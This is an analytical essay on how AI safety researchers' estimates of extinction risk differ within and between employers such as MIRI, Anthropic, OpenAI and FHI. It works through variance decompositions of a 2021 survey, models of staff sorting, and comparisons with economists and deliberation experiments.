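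Amodei's 25% doesn't show that he is more worried than Hubinger. "Really, really badly" could include disasters that most people survive, and Amodei gave no deadline, while Hubinger was estimating the chance that every human dies within ten years. Amodei, Altman and Hassabis all signed the 2023 statement, but it contains no probability. Someone who put the chance of extinction at 1% could reasonably have signed it, since a 1% chance of killing everybody is comparable with the danger from a pandemic. Their signatures therefore don't show whether Altman and Hassabis agree with Amodei about the size of the risk.

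LeCun's denial covers only three years. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, similarly told CBS News there was a 0% chance of AI ending humanity by 2030. Somebody could accept both statements and still put the risk by 2036 at 10%, though LeCun's other remarks make clear that he wouldn't. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has dismissed fears of extinction since at least 2016 and doesn't seem to have given a probability.

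Leaders' views are a poor guide to those of their staff. Musk's highest estimate of the risk is close to Amodei's, yet thezvi singled out Musk's company as conspicuously missing from the letter. At Meta, 62 employees signed even though Zuckerberg is dismissive of the risk. One of them was Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, who wrote that AI able to outperform the best people on almost every measure was very close and would bring unprecedented safety risks. LeCun's views no longer represent those of Meta's scientific leadership.

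### Disagreement inside Anthropic

Anthropic looks like the most worried company by most of these measures, but its staff hold different views. Jeremy Hadfield, a member of its technical staff, wrote under the letter that he didn't believe the current pace of AI development was dangerous yet. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager in operations, called it "insane and suicidal" to build things smarter than people when nobody knows how to keep them under control.

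However, they were judging different things. Hadfield was talking about the pace in July 2026, and he added that faster AI research could make that pace dangerous within a couple of years. Edwards-Appell was judging the industry's whole aim. The two might give the same p(doom), though this is not very likely. Neither has safety research as their listed job, so their comments illustrate the range of views in Anthropic's workforce rather than in its safety team.

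Hubinger and Leike of the safety team are a better-matched pair, since both work on alignment and signed the letter. Hubinger called alignment hard and unsolved in a post in late 2025, while Leike called it increasingly solvable in a post in early 2026. Someone who read only Hubinger's post would get a very different idea of what Anthropic's alignment researchers think than someone who read only Leike's.

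Hubinger described the state of the problem and Leike described its direction, so their descriptions are compatible. A researcher who gave alignment a 40% chance of being solved in time a year ago and now gives it 60% would naturally write that the problem looks increasingly solvable. Another who has said 60% all along would naturally write that it is still hard and unsolved, although the two now agree on the probability. Hubinger and Leike may still disagree by a lot, but their posts don't give probabilities for the same event, so readers can't tell how much.

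Google's safety researchers also differ in emphasis. Zachary Kenton, who leads a team working on ways to oversee AI systems, wrote under the letter that oversight is a tractable problem but needs more research and time. His position resembles that of Lena, who thinks alignment is solvable if developers take the time. Xerxes Dotiwalla, who says he has dedicated his career to AGI safety and alignment, wrote that people can test whether an AI system behaves well, but not yet whether it will keep doing so when it matters.

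### Whether company safety teams are optimists

Company safety teams include people who think the risk is substantial. Hubinger and Nanda both put the probability of extinction at 10% or more, and Carlsmith's estimate of the risk is also in double digits. In 2021, six OpenAI respondents already averaged 21% on a related question.

Whether these researchers count as optimists depends on the comparison. Nolan reports that the typical machine learning researcher in a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts put the chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome at 5%. The figure rose to 10% when the question specified that people had lost control of advanced AI. It should have been no higher, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so the wording alone seems to have doubled the answer. Hubinger and Nanda are at least as worried as the typical researcher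 in that survey.

Company safety researchers may still be optimists compared with MIRI. Soares, criticizing the letter's mild opening, described experts as divided between those who put the chance of civilization's destruction at 2% to 20% and those who put it at 90% or more. This is one participant's rough summary, and it omits everyone in between. But a company researcher whose estimate was 15% would belong to his lower group, even if that number sounded terrifying on television. The statements of September 2026 are therefore consistent with the weaker claim that company safety teams have a lower average estimate than the most pessimistic nonprofits.

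That average depends more on the researchers who say nothing in public than on those who speak. Suppose a company has 60 safety researchers, six of whom say publicly that they put the risk at 20%. If the other 54 average 3%, the team's average is 4.7%, but if they agree with the six, it is 20%. We can't tell from the public record which case is true, and it is unclear whether worried people are more or less likely to speak. Palisade looked for people with warnings, which favours the worried. But its participants also said that the companies celebrate employees who build new models more than those who urge caution, which would make worried staff keep quiet.

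Researchers' freedom to speak probably also differs between companies. Suppose two companies each have 40 safety researchers who put the risk above 10%. If ten speak out at one company and two at the other, the public concludes that the first is more pessimistic. Anthropic declined to comment when its researchers posted their warnings, and in the following weeks it appeared in far more headlines about extinction than Meta did. The headlines may have reflected the difference in candour as much as any difference in belief.

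Some outsiders suspect a commercial motive behind the warnings. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations, told the BBC that some of the messaging could be "PR and marketing" before the companies sell shares to the public, according to International Business Times. She then pleaded with investors not to put money into Anthropic, which suggests that advertising a 10% chance of killing everyone could drive investors away. A marketing motive would explain executives' remarks better than it would explain Carlsmith's essay, in which he admits that neither Anthropic nor anyone else has an adequate plan.

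A reporter could easily get better evidence. The companies publish safety papers with long author lists, such as Google DeepMind's 2025 plan. The reporter could ask every current employee on such a list for the probability of one carefully worded event by one date, promise anonymity, and publish the answers along with the number who refused. The people listed aren't a random sample of a safety team either, but at least they wouldn't have selected themselves because they had something alarming or funny to say.

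## Calculating how much disagreement lies between organizations

MIRI's five respondents answered very differently from everyone else who named an employer in Bensinger's 2021 survey. But colleagues also disagreed with each other, so this gap doesn't show that most of the disagreement was between employers. Using the law of total variance, a standard result in probability theory, we can measure the disagreement between employers and within them separately.

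### The law of total variance

The variance of a set of numbers is the average of their squared distances from the mean. When researchers are grouped by employer, the total variance of their estimates equals the average variance within organizations plus the variance of the organizations' averages. Larger organizations count for more in both terms. If Y is a researcher's estimate and G is their employer,

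Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | G)] + Var(E[Y | G]).

E stands for an average, and "| G" means "among people with the same employer".

Suppose two people at one organization put the risk at 10% and 20%, and two people at another put it at 40% and 50%. The organizations average 15% and 45%, and the overall average is 30%. Everyone is 5 points from their own organization's average, so the variance within organizations is 5², or 25. Each organization's average is 15 points from the overall average, so the variance between organizations is 15², or 225. The total variance is 250, which equals the average of the four people's squared distances from 30%, (20² + 10² + 10² + 20²) / 4.

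The two terms add up exactly to the total because each person's difference from the overall average equals their difference from their organization's average plus that average's difference from the overall average. Squaring this sum also produces a cross term, but the cross terms cancel within each organization because its members' differences from their own average sum to zero.

The between-organization share is the second term divided by the total, here 225/250, or 90%. It is 0% if every organization has the same average and 100% if all colleagues agree. Statisticians call the share eta squared when they calculate it from a sample. Kroes and Finley (2023), in *Demystifying Omega Squared*, describe it as the proportion of variance that group membership accounts for. "Accounts for" has only an arithmetic meaning here, since either sorting or influence could produce a share of 90%.

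### The 2021 answers

Bensinger published the individual answers, so both terms can be calculated for the 27 people who named an employer. The figures below use the question about AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended. The overall average answer was 37.4%. Variances are in squared percentage points.

| Employer | Replies | Average | Variance among colleagues | Squared distance from the overall average |
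|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 5 | 80% | 195 | 1,811 |
| CHAI or UC Berkeley | 2 | 39% | 576 | 2 |
| Open Philanthropy | 4 | 35% | 323 | 5 |
| FHI | 10 | 27% | 345 | 113 |
| OpenAI | 6 | 21% | 121 | 281 |

When each organization is weighted by its number of replies, the variance is 281 within organizations and 441 between them. Differences between organizations therefore account for 61% of the total variance of 722. MIRI contributes about three quarters of the between-organization variance.

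Nearly all of the clustering remains if everyone outside MIRI is treated as one group. The 22 people elsewhere averaged 27.8%, or 52.2 points less than MIRI's respondents. For two groups, the between term is the product of their shares of the sample and the squared gap:

(5/27) × (22/27) × 52.2² ≈ 411.

That is 57% of the total. Distinguishing the other four employers from one another adds only four points.

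Without MIRI, the share falls to 11%. Small groups have different averages even when nobody has sorted themselves, and assigning 22 answers at random to groups of these four sizes would produce an expected share of 14%, which is higher than the 11% observed. The results are similar for the other question, about too little safety research, where the share is 58% with MIRI and 19% without it.

The division between companies and everyone else, which is the one people usually describe, accounts for much less of the disagreement. Comparing OpenAI's six respondents with the other 21 gives a share of 11%, or 6% without MIRI. With two groups, chance alone would give about 4% and 5%. In 2021, knowing that someone worked at MIRI was therefore much more informative about their view than knowing only that they worked at a company. With six company respondents, however, a moderate difference could easily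 have gone undetected.

### How much one organization counts

The share also depends on how many people each organization contributes. Five of these 27 respondents were from MIRI, compared with one of 43 in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, the 2020 survey that left out the companies. If MIRI made up the same fraction of respondents as in 2020, but people's views were still those they gave Bensinger, the two-group share would be about 16% instead of 57%.

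Both figures are correct, but they describe different sets of people, and a very unusual organization accounts for little of the total variance if it is tiny. To describe the field, the organizers should weight each organization by the number of eligible people it employs, rather than by how many of them replied. About 17 of the 117 people who received Bensinger's survey were at MIRI. Weighting MIRI by that proportion gives a two-group share of 52%, assuming that the people who didn't reply resembled those who did.

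A difference between organizations can also matter to an individual even when it accounts for only a small share of the whole field's disagreement. An official briefed only by MIRI would have heard risk estimates averaging about 50 points higher than those elsewhere, whether MIRI employed a fifth of the field or a fiftieth.

### Correcting for chance

If each of the 27 respondents had worked for a different organization, eta squared would have been 100% however they answered. If employer makes no difference, the expected eta squared for N people in k organizations is (k − 1)/(N − 1). For 27 people in five organizations, this is 4/26, or about 15%.

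Kroes and Finley explain that even if several groups have the same true average, the averages of small samples from them will differ by chance, and eta squared includes these chance differences. They therefore consider it suitable for describing the people in a sample but not for estimating the share of variation that lies between groups in a wider population. Bliese and Halverson (1998), in *Group-Size and Measures of Group-Level Properties*, also warned that it can give biased estimates of how much groups differ.

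A correction subtracts the amount that chance would be expected to add. The method works with sums of squared distances instead of averages. In the 2021 data the between-organization sum is 11,901, and the within-organization sum is 7,592. Dividing the latter by 22 (the 27 people minus the five employers) gives 345. Chance should add about 345 for each employer after the first, or 1,380 in all. The corrected share is

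(11,901 − 1,380) / (11,901 + 7,592) ≈ 54%.

This measure is called epsilon squared. Omega squared, which Kroes and Finley recommend, also adds 345 to the denominator and gives 53%. Okada (2013), in *Is Omega Squared Less Biased?*, compared the measures in simulations with a million repetitions per condition. Epsilon squared had the least bias, and omega squared the smallest typical error. The choice hardly matters here. Without MIRI, both corrected shares are slightly negative, which analysts would normally report as zero.

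### The intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation answers a slightly different question. It assumes that the organizations in the survey are a random sample from a larger population of organizations, and estimates

ρ = variance between organizations / (variance between organizations + variance within them)

for that population. Shieh (2012), in *A comparison of two indices for the intraclass correlation coefficient*, also describes ρ as the correlation between the answers of two people in the same group. If ρ is zero, two colleagues resemble each other no more than two strangers from the field do.

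The usual estimate, ICC(1), compares two mean squares. The between mean square is the between sum divided by one less than the number of organizations, 11,901/4 or 2,975. The within mean square is the 345 from before. When group sizes differ, the formula also needs an adjusted group size, which is 5.07 here:

(2,975 − 345) / (2,975 + 4.07 × 345) ≈ 60%.

The result is higher than the 54% from epsilon squared mainly because the formula allows for organizations that weren't in the sample. Five organizations drawn at random will usually differ a little less from one another than those in the whole population do. The result is also very uncertain, with a conventional 95% interval of roughly 23% to 93%, even assuming the estimates are bell-shaped. Without MIRI the ICC(1) is negative, again effectively zero, but the interval reaches about 65%, so the 2021 data can't rule out substantial clustering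 among the other organizations.

The appropriate measure depends on what the reader wants to know:

- Eta squared describes the people who actually answered. It is the right choice if everyone at the organizations of interest replied.
- Omega squared or epsilon squared suits a partial sample from particular employers, such as the frontier companies. There are only a few of these, and nobody drew them at random from a larger population.
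- The intraclass correlation suits a general question about organizations, such as how alike colleagues usually are at the safety nonprofits a funder might support. It needs a broad selection of organizations, which the 2021 survey did not have.

Even 23%, the bottom of the interval with MIRI included, would be fairly high for research on groups. Shieh cites an earlier finding that ICC(1) values are typically between 5% and 20%.

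### Percentages and log-odds

Variance in percentage points treats the step from 1% to 2% as equal to the step from 50% to 51%. Log-odds, defined as ln(p/(1 − p)), give much more weight to differences near 0% and 100%. The choice of scale could have changed the conclusion, but it did not. With log-odds, the five-employer share in 2021 falls from 61% to 55%, and the share without MIRI falls from 11% to 9%.

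Suppose half the staff of one organization put the risk at 0.1% and the other half at 0.2%, while the staff of another organization of the same size are split between 2% and 40%. Measured in percentage points, 38% of the disagreement lies between the organizations, because the estimates within the second are so far apart. Measured in log-odds, the share is 75%, because even the lowest estimate at the second organization is ten times the highest at the first.

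Percentage points are better for someone who wants to know how far off a guess about a researcher's estimate is likely to be, while log-odds are better for someone who cares whether a risk is one in a thousand or one in fifty. An answer of 0% or 100% has infinite log-odds, so the analyst has to replace it with something like 0.1% or 99.9%, and the result can depend heavily on the replacement. A sensible analyst would choose the scale before seeing the answers and report the other as a check.

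### Averages that describe nobody

FHI's ten respondents seem to have formed two groups. Six answered between 10% and 15%, and the other four between 40% and 56%. Their average of 27% didn't describe any of them, and an official who was told only the average would have wrongly imagined a moderate consensus.

The between-organization share uses only each organization's average, so it doesn't reflect differences in how answers are spread within organizations. Suppose everyone at one organization puts the risk at 30%, while half the people at another say 5% and half say 55%. Both organizations average 30%, so the share is zero. Knowing where someone works would still help a lot in predicting their answer, because everyone at the first organization says 30% and nobody at the second does. Survey organizers should therefore publish each organization's distribution as well as its average, if it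 has enough staff to protect their anonymity.

### Missing employers and ambiguous questions

A serious weakness of the 2021 calculation is that it leaves out the people who named no employer, whose answers varied more than those of the 27 people in the table. Adding the four of them who answered 80% or more would cut the five-employer share from 61% to 34% if they all worked at OpenAI, or raise it to 73% if they all worked at MIRI. These four answers could therefore change the result more than any choice between statistical measures.

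A difference in question wording creates little false clustering unless it moves the answers a lot. Two equally large organizations might have the same distribution of views, with a standard deviation of 24 points, as at the 2026 Summit on Existential Security. If the wording raised every answer at one organization by ten points, only 4% of the variance in answers would lie between the organizations. If it raised them by 34 points, the gap between the Harvard audience and the AI researchers, the share would be 33%.

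Differing interpretations among colleagues seem to have hidden only a little clustering in 2021. Like the two FHI respondents, a MIRI respondent gave a lower alternative figure in Bensinger's survey. This respondent answered 96% but wrote that the figure might be more like 85% if AI developers who didn't care about the outcome counted as having got what they intended. Using these three alternative answers raises the share from 61% to 67%. Without MIRI, it rises from 11% to 17%, which is still close to the chance figure.

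Unstable opinions also make colleagues seem to disagree more than they do. If mood typically moved each answer by about ten points in either direction, it would account for roughly 100 of the total variance of 722, nearly all of it within organizations. Differences between organizations would then account for around 70% of the variance in people's settled opinions.

### Job type

An organization's staff may disagree with other researchers because of the work they do rather than where they do it. Bensinger asked people whether they had done a lot of technical safety research, or a lot of governance research or strategy analysis. All five respondents from MIRI, both from CHAI and five of the six from OpenAI ticked the technical box, but nobody from Open Philanthropy did.

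The distinction between technical and governance work doesn't explain MIRI's high estimates. Outside MIRI, technical researchers averaged 29%, those who ticked only the governance box averaged 28%, and those who ticked neither averaged 26%. Among the 15 technical researchers at all the named employers, the between-organization share is 71%, compared with the 21% expected by chance.

But "technical" covers both people who prove theorems about idealized agents and people who run experiments on language models. If MIRI's respondents were mostly theorists and OpenAI's mostly experimenters, the survey can't separate the effect of the employer from that of the specialty. A larger survey could compare organizations within each specialty, provided that enough of them employ both theorists and experimenters. If an organization employs only theorists, no statistical adjustment can show what experimenters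 there would think.

### How many replies are enough

With five organizations and n replies from each, the share of disagreement expected to lie between organizations by chance is 4/(5n − 1). To keep this share below 5%, 5n − 1 must be more than 80, so each organization needs at least 17 replies.

Even when chance produces an average share below 5%, it will sometimes produce a much larger one. The last column below shows the share that chance would exceed only one time in 20, if the estimates roughly follow a bell curve.

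| Replies from each of five organizations | Average share from chance alone | Share that chance exceeds 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17% | 36% |
| 10 | 8% | 19% |
| 20 | 4% | 9% |
| 40 | 2% | 5% |

With five replies from each organization, even a result of 30% could easily arise by chance. Twenty replies from each, or 100 in total, would be enough to distinguish a result of 10% from no clustering. These numbers hold only if the respondents are a random sample of each organization's staff.

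For a claim about organizations in general, adding organizations helps more than adding people from each one. Shieh simulated estimates with a true intraclass correlation of 50%. With four groups of five people, the estimate, ICC(1), was too low by 8.2 percentage points on average. Increasing the group size to 50 reduced the error only to 7.1 points, while using ten groups of five reduced it to 3.3. This corrected Bliese and Halverson's claim that the number of groups doesn't bias ICC(1).

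If a survey of five organizations with 20 replies each gave an intraclass correlation of 30%, the 95% interval would be roughly 10% to 80%. With 20 organizations and ten replies each, it would be about 16% to 51%. The field may not have 20 separate organizations with ten safety researchers each, so a precise general figure may be unobtainable.

### What a share of 10%, 30% or 60% would mean

Knowing a researcher's employer multiplies the typical error of a guess about their view by √(1 − share). A share of 60% therefore reduces the error by about 37%. It doesn't mean that someone can guess a researcher's view correctly 60% of the time. The next table assumes two equally large groups, company staff and nonprofit staff, with the nonprofit group more worried. It also assumes bell-shaped estimates with an overall standard deviation of 24 points, so someone who doesn't know a researcher's employer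 and guesses the overall average would typically be off by 24 points.

| Between-organization share | Typical error when the employer is known | Gap between the two averages | Chance that a random nonprofit researcher is more worried than a random company researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23 points | 15 points | 68% |
| 30% | 20 points | 26 points | 82% |
| 60% | 15 points | 37 points | 96% |

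If 10% of the disagreement lay between organizations, a reporter who assumed that a company researcher was less worried than a nonprofit researcher would be wrong about a third of the time. Knowing the employer would barely help the reporter guess anyone's risk estimate, although a 15-point gap in averages could still matter to a funder. At 30%, the reporter could usually tell from their employers which of two researchers was more worried, but many individuals would still be closer to the other group's average. At 60%, the reporter could make that comparison with more confidence and roughly guess each person's estimate, and hearing from only one group would give a badly distorted picture of the field.

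These interpretations apply only when the disagreement is between two large groups, which it wasn't in 2021. The expected answer from someone at OpenAI was only six points lower than from someone at FHI, while answers within FHI differed by as much as 46 points.

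## Working out whether sorting changes the field as a whole

Organizations can drift far apart in their views while the overall distribution of researchers' views in the field stays the same. For example, in a field of 200 researchers, half might put the risk at 10% and half at 50%, with 100 researchers working at a company and the other 100 at a nonprofit.

Suppose a company and a nonprofit each employ 50 researchers who put the risk at 10% and 50 who put it at 50%. Both staffs average 30%, so the between-organization share of the variance is zero. If people then change jobs until the company has 80 researchers at 10% and 20 at 50%, and the nonprofit has the reverse, the company averages 18% and the nonprofit 42%. Each average is 12 points from the field's, so the variance between organizations is 12², or 144. The total variance is 400, which makes the between-organization share 36%. But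 the field still has 100 people at 10% and 100 at 50%, so its mean is still 30% and its standard deviation is still 20 points.

### Why changing jobs can't change the distribution

The same is true for any number of employers and any set of opinions. For any risk level t, the number of researchers in the field whose estimate is t or lower is the sum of the counts at each organization. When one of these researchers changes employer, the count falls by one at the old employer and rises by one at the new one, so the total stays the same. When someone with a higher estimate moves, none of the counts change. Since this holds for every t, the whole distribution stays the same, including the median and the number of people above any particular figure.

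Any increase in the variance between organizations must therefore be matched by an equal decrease in the variance within them, which falls from 400 to 256 in the example. Researchers who judged the field by their own office would think that people had come to agree more.

If a fraction s of the company's staff have the lower estimate, and the same fraction of the nonprofit's staff have the higher one, the share is (2s − 1)². It rises slowly at first, to only 4% for a 60–40 split, but reaches 64% for a 90–10 split. Mild sorting would be undetectable in a survey as small as Bensinger's, where chance alone would produce a share of about 15%.

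The proof assumes that nobody changes their mind, enters the field or leaves it, and that everybody is counted. Someone who surveyed only the nonprofit would see its average rise from 30% to 42%, and might report that safety researchers were growing more worried. Repeating the 2020 survey, which left out the companies, would have led to the same problem.

### Changes that can move the field

The table starts from the 80–20 split and makes one change at a time.

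| Change | Company average | Nonprofit average | Field's mean | Field's standard deviation | Between-organization share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 42% | 30% | 20 points | 36% |
| Everyone moves a quarter of the way to their employer's average | 18% | 42% | 30% | 17 points | 50% |
| Company staff halve their odds of catastrophe, and nonprofit staff double theirs | 11% | 57% | 34% | 28 points | 68% |
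| The company's 20 worried researchers leave the field | 10% | 42% | 28% | 20 points | 64% |
| Those 20 join the nonprofit instead | 10% | 43% | 30% | 20 points | 67% |
| The company hires 100 newcomers with the same mix of views as its staff | 18% | 42% | 26% | 20 points | 33% |

Influence among colleagues reduces the spread of opinion. At the company, people who put the risk at 10% move to 12%, and people who put it at 50% move to 42%. These moves cancel out, so the average stays at 18%. The field's variance falls from 400 to 288 squared percentage points.

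Sorting limits how much colleagues can reduce disagreement by influencing each other. If the same 200 people were evenly mixed, everyone would move towards 30% and the variance would fall further, to 225. If they were completely sorted, nobody would have a colleague who disagreed, and the variance would stay at 400. Sorting can therefore preserve a disagreement in the field while keeping people from encountering it at work.

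Influence can also move the mean if some people are more easily swayed than others. If the company's worried minority moves from 50% to 42% and nobody else moves, the field's mean falls to 29.2%.

Groups can also move apart. If the company's average fell by three points and the nonprofit's rose by three, the field's mean would stay at 30%. But people who find arguments equally persuasive may change their estimates by different numbers of points. Halving the odds lowers an estimate of 10% to about 5%, while doubling them raises an estimate of 50% to 67%. If the company's staff all halved their odds and the nonprofit's all doubled theirs, the field's mean would rise to 34%, because most of the company's staff start near the bottom of the scale and have little room to fall.

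Attrition changes the field as a whole only when people leave the field, and an employer may not be able to tell from its own records whether they did. If the company's worried researchers leave, it is left with the same 80 people who put the risk at 10%, whether the others join the nonprofit or retrain as teachers, but the field's mean falls only if they retrain.

Once researchers have sorted, the field's average depends on which organizations grow or shrink, because the people who join or leave can be typical of their employer but not of the field. If 16 company researchers at 10% and four at 50% took up other careers, the company's average would stay at 18%, but the field's would rise to 31.3%. If the sorted company instead doubled in size by hiring newcomers to the field who resembled its present staff, the field's average would fall to 26%. An evenly mixed company could double in the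 same way without changing the field's average.

Unequal attention changes only what outsiders think the field believes. If reporters quote typical staff, and quote the company three times as often as the nonprofit, an outsider hears an average of 0.75 × 18 + 0.25 × 42, or 24%. If every company researcher they quoted came from the worried 20, the average would be 48%. Public attention in September 2026 fit this second case. Axios reports that Coxon's resignation post drew over 110 million views, and that an online panic followed as millions learned that AI researchers routinely estimate the risk of extinction. Influential people had been giving similar figures for years, so the public's impression of the field probably changed much faster than the field did.

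### Experiments on like-minded groups

Experiments can test whether influence pulls colleagues together or pushes organizations apart. In the best-known one, 63 people from mostly liberal Boulder and mostly conservative Colorado Springs discussed affirmative action, climate change and same-sex civil unions, in groups made up of residents of a single city. Sunstein, Schkade and Hastie (2006) report in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* that the liberals became more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives more conservative. Opinion within the groups became less diverse, and the division between the cities grew significantly. In *When Deliberation Produces Extremism*, Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2010) add that even anonymous opinions became more extreme and more alike, so people weren't just going along with the group in public.

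If safety researchers behaved like this, the between-organization share would rise, since variance between organizations would grow and variance within them would shrink. Total disagreement in the field could rise or fall. In the example, moving everyone a quarter of the way towards their colleagues removes 112 from the total variance. The two averages would have to move from 18% and 42% to 14% and 46% to offset that.

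Later research makes the Colorado result look less general. For *Deliberation within and across Enclaves* (2013), Grönlund, Herne and Setälä surveyed a random sample of adults around Turku in Finland about immigration. They left out the moderates and randomly assigned people on each side to like-minded or mixed groups. The 207 participants heard a neutral briefing, then talked in their groups for about four hours, with a trained moderator and written rules about respecting and justifying opinions.

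People who opposed immigration became more permissive even when they talked only to each other, by 0.67 points on a 14-point scale, compared with 1.8 points in mixed groups. Supporters didn't change their views in mixed groups and became slightly more permissive in like-minded ones. Only that last change fits the Colorado pattern, and it was barely significant. All the significant changes were toward permissiveness, so the overall mean moved that way too. Separating opponents from supporters also preserved about 1.1 points of disagreement that mixed discussion would have removed.

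The Finnish experiment also had an attrition problem. Of the 183 opponents of immigration invited to the event, 97 stayed away, and those who came were significantly more moderate than those who didn't. The opponents who attended were therefore more moderate on average than the full group invited, even before the discussion began.

A much larger analysis found little of either effect. In *Deliberative Distortions?*, Luskin, Sood and colleagues (2022) examined 21 Deliberative Polls, events where members of the public discuss policy in small groups designed to encourage them to weigh arguments with an open mind. In each of 2,601 cases of one group discussing one issue, they measured whether the spread of opinion shrank and whether the group's average moved towards the nearer extreme. Opinions converged only a little, and the averages moved, if anything, slightly away from the extremes.

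A safety team's conversations probably fall between the Colorado and Finnish cases. Luskin and colleagues argue that studies of everyday talk reveal little about real deliberation, because in most everyday discussions people know little about the subject, already agree, and avoid the points on which they disagree. Safety researchers know their subject well, but members of a sorted team would mostly agree already, and their lunch conversations don't start with a neutral briefing.

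*Deliberation and Polarization*, a preprint about a laboratory experiment with 216 people, also found that discussion moderated opinion. Participants divided real money between themselves and a local refugee organization, and discussion moved their decisions towards benchmarks of fairness. People may easily agree on what a fair split looks like. The probability of human extinction has no such obvious reference point, so I expect this result to transfer less well than the others.

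### Safety researchers before and after changing employer

Nobody appears to have published risk estimates from the same safety researchers before and after they changed employer. Bensinger's 2021 survey, *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*, went to people who had recently left OpenAI, but it covers a single 23-day period, so it can't show whether anyone's estimate had changed.

Carlsmith provided the "before" estimate for such a comparison when he announced his move to Anthropic, putting the risk in double digits. He also wrote that a company might be an echo chamber and that people are easily influenced by the views around them. He felt lucky to have published many of his own views before joining, and planned to stay in touch with people who think differently, but he didn't rule out learning things that would bring him closer to his colleagues' views. If he gave a new estimate,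 it would be hard to compare with "double-digit" because that range is so wide. A new figure of 12% could mean that he hadn't moved or that he had come down from 60%. If he had changed his mind, it would also be hard to tell whether his colleagues or new evidence were the reason.

The closest thing to a direct measurement comes from the Harvard event in March 2026, where MIRI's president, Nate Soares, gave a short talk and then answered questions and counterarguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which Soares co-wrote, reports that the average estimate of the risk among 89 attendees rose from 50.5% to 56.9% in about an hour. The average rose by 12 points among those who had heard only a little about the subject before, and by three points among those who had heard a great deal. Of the ten who called themselves experts, eight kept the same estimate and two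 lowered theirs.

Attendees answered straight after hearing one side's leading advocate, so some may have felt pressure to give a higher figure, and nobody checked whether the change lasted. The answer options were ranges up to 20 points wide, so the size of each person's change is uncertain. Still, newcomers are plausibly easier to influence. In Chinoy and Koenen's data on job changes, only workers without a party shifted towards the politics of a new workplace. If the same is true of AI risk, employers have the most influence on recruits who are new to the subject, and little on someone like Carlsmith.

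The evidence on attrition consists mostly of resignations that made the news. 10News reported that Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research, left with a public letter saying that "the world is in peril". Fortune (2026) notes that several researchers have resigned publicly over the past few years with warnings of catastrophe, and that most of the public criticism has been directed at OpenAI. These cases probably exaggerate how much more often worried researchers leave than others, because a researcher who quits after deciding that the danger is overblown has little reason to publish a letter.

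Some of the best-known departures, including those of Anthropic's founders and Jan Leike from OpenAI, didn't take anyone out of the field. Coxon is harder to classify because he worked on pretraining. By a strict definition, he was never a safety researcher, so his resignation didn't change the field's average view of the risk.

There is a little more evidence on people entering the field. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that the AI experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Recruiting experienced machine learning engineers who know little about safety would therefore probably lower the field's average estimate of the risk at first. The recruits' estimates should later rise if learning the arguments makes people worry, but may not if people who already worry are just more likely to read them.

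### How far the claim about disagreement holds

Arithmetic is enough to show that sorting alone widens disagreement between organizations more than it moves the field. The gap between the company and the nonprofit grows from zero to 24 points, while the field as a whole doesn't move.

Once influence, entry and attrition are included, whether the claim holds is an open empirical question, though it could hold despite quite large changes in the field. If the sorted company kept growing by hiring newcomers like its staff, the field's mean would approach 18%, a fall of 12 points, which is half the gap between the two organizations. Attrition could lower the mean further. Suppose the nonprofit's 80 worried researchers all lost hope because they were surrounded by equally gloomy colleagues, and quit the field. The nonprofit would average 10%, eight points below the company, while the field's mean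 would have fallen by 13 points to 17%, so the claim would be false. If only half of them quit, the claim would still be true, with a gap of 19 points and a fall in the mean of five.

To find out which of these changes is happening, survey organizers would have to question the same people every year, including those who leave the field. Comparing the field's average estimate from one year to the next isn't enough. Suppose that in one year, 20 of the 200 researchers leave, with estimates averaging 18%, and 40 newcomers join, with estimates averaging 20%. The 180 who stay each raise their estimate by two percentage points. The field's average rises only from 30% to 30.9%, so a reader who saw just those two figures would conclude that hardly anyone had changed their mind.

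## Checking against economics, climate science and public health

No survey of AI safety researchers is large enough to show how strongly an employer predicts a researcher's view. Experts in some older fields have answered similar questions in larger numbers, on subjects from the minimum wage to nuclear waste. Their answers show how much experts' views can differ between employers, and sometimes suggest why.

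### Economists and their departments

Economists have long said that their departments differ in outlook, much as people say AI safety organizations do. Macroeconomists, who study growth, inflation and unemployment, used to speak of "freshwater" departments near the Great Lakes, such as Chicago, Minnesota and Rochester, and "saltwater" departments near the coasts, such as Harvard, MIT and Berkeley. The freshwater departments had a reputation for trusting markets, and the saltwater ones for seeing more problems that governments could usefully correct.

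Gordon and Dahl (2013), in *Views among Economists*, tested whether leading departments still formed camps. They studied 41 prominent economists on a University of Chicago business school panel that drew equally on seven top departments. Between September 2011 and October 2012, the panel members said whether they agreed with 80 policy statements. Gordon and Dahl calculated how each member's answers differed from the panel's overall pattern, then measured how closely these differences matched in each of the 820 possible pairs.

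The average correlation between two panel members was 0.083. It was only 0.008 higher for two people in the same department, and allowing for sampling error, the true difference could be at most about 0.04. Having a PhD from the same university made equally little difference. Two economists with the same specialty agreed more often. Two who had worked in Washington for the same political party also seemed to agree more often, but the evidence for this was weaker.

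The amount of existing research on a subject mattered far more than an economist's department. Only 6% of answers contradicted the panel's prevailing view. Economists were about eight percentage points less likely to contradict it on a subject with a large academic literature than on one with none, and 25 points less likely to be uncertain. The most divisive statement was that cheap natural gas from fracking would significantly stimulate American exports. Little research existed on this in 2012, and the panel split almost evenly among agreement, disagreement and uncertainty.

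Economists' confidence did differ by department. On a ten-point scale, panel members at Yale rated their confidence about one point higher than those at Berkeley, and people with Chicago PhDs rated theirs 1.5 points higher than people with Berkeley PhDs. A listener might easily mistake this difference in confidence for a difference of opinion. Two safety teams could likewise have the same average p(doom) while one states it much more firmly.

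There are several reasons not to generalize from this panel. *An Amazing Consensus among Economists*, a critical blog post, objects that 41 hand-picked people can't represent the profession. It cites a wider survey in which only 49.3% of economics professors opposed raising the minimum wage, and in which Democrats and Republicans often gave quite different answers. The panel's organizers also deliberately included people with different politics, and if they did so within each department, they would have removed some of the clustering that Gordon and Dahl were looking for. Panel members answered under their own names on a public website, which may have discouraged unusual opinions. Rochester and UCLA, two of the four departments that Gordon and Dahl describe as traditionally conservative, weren't on the panel.

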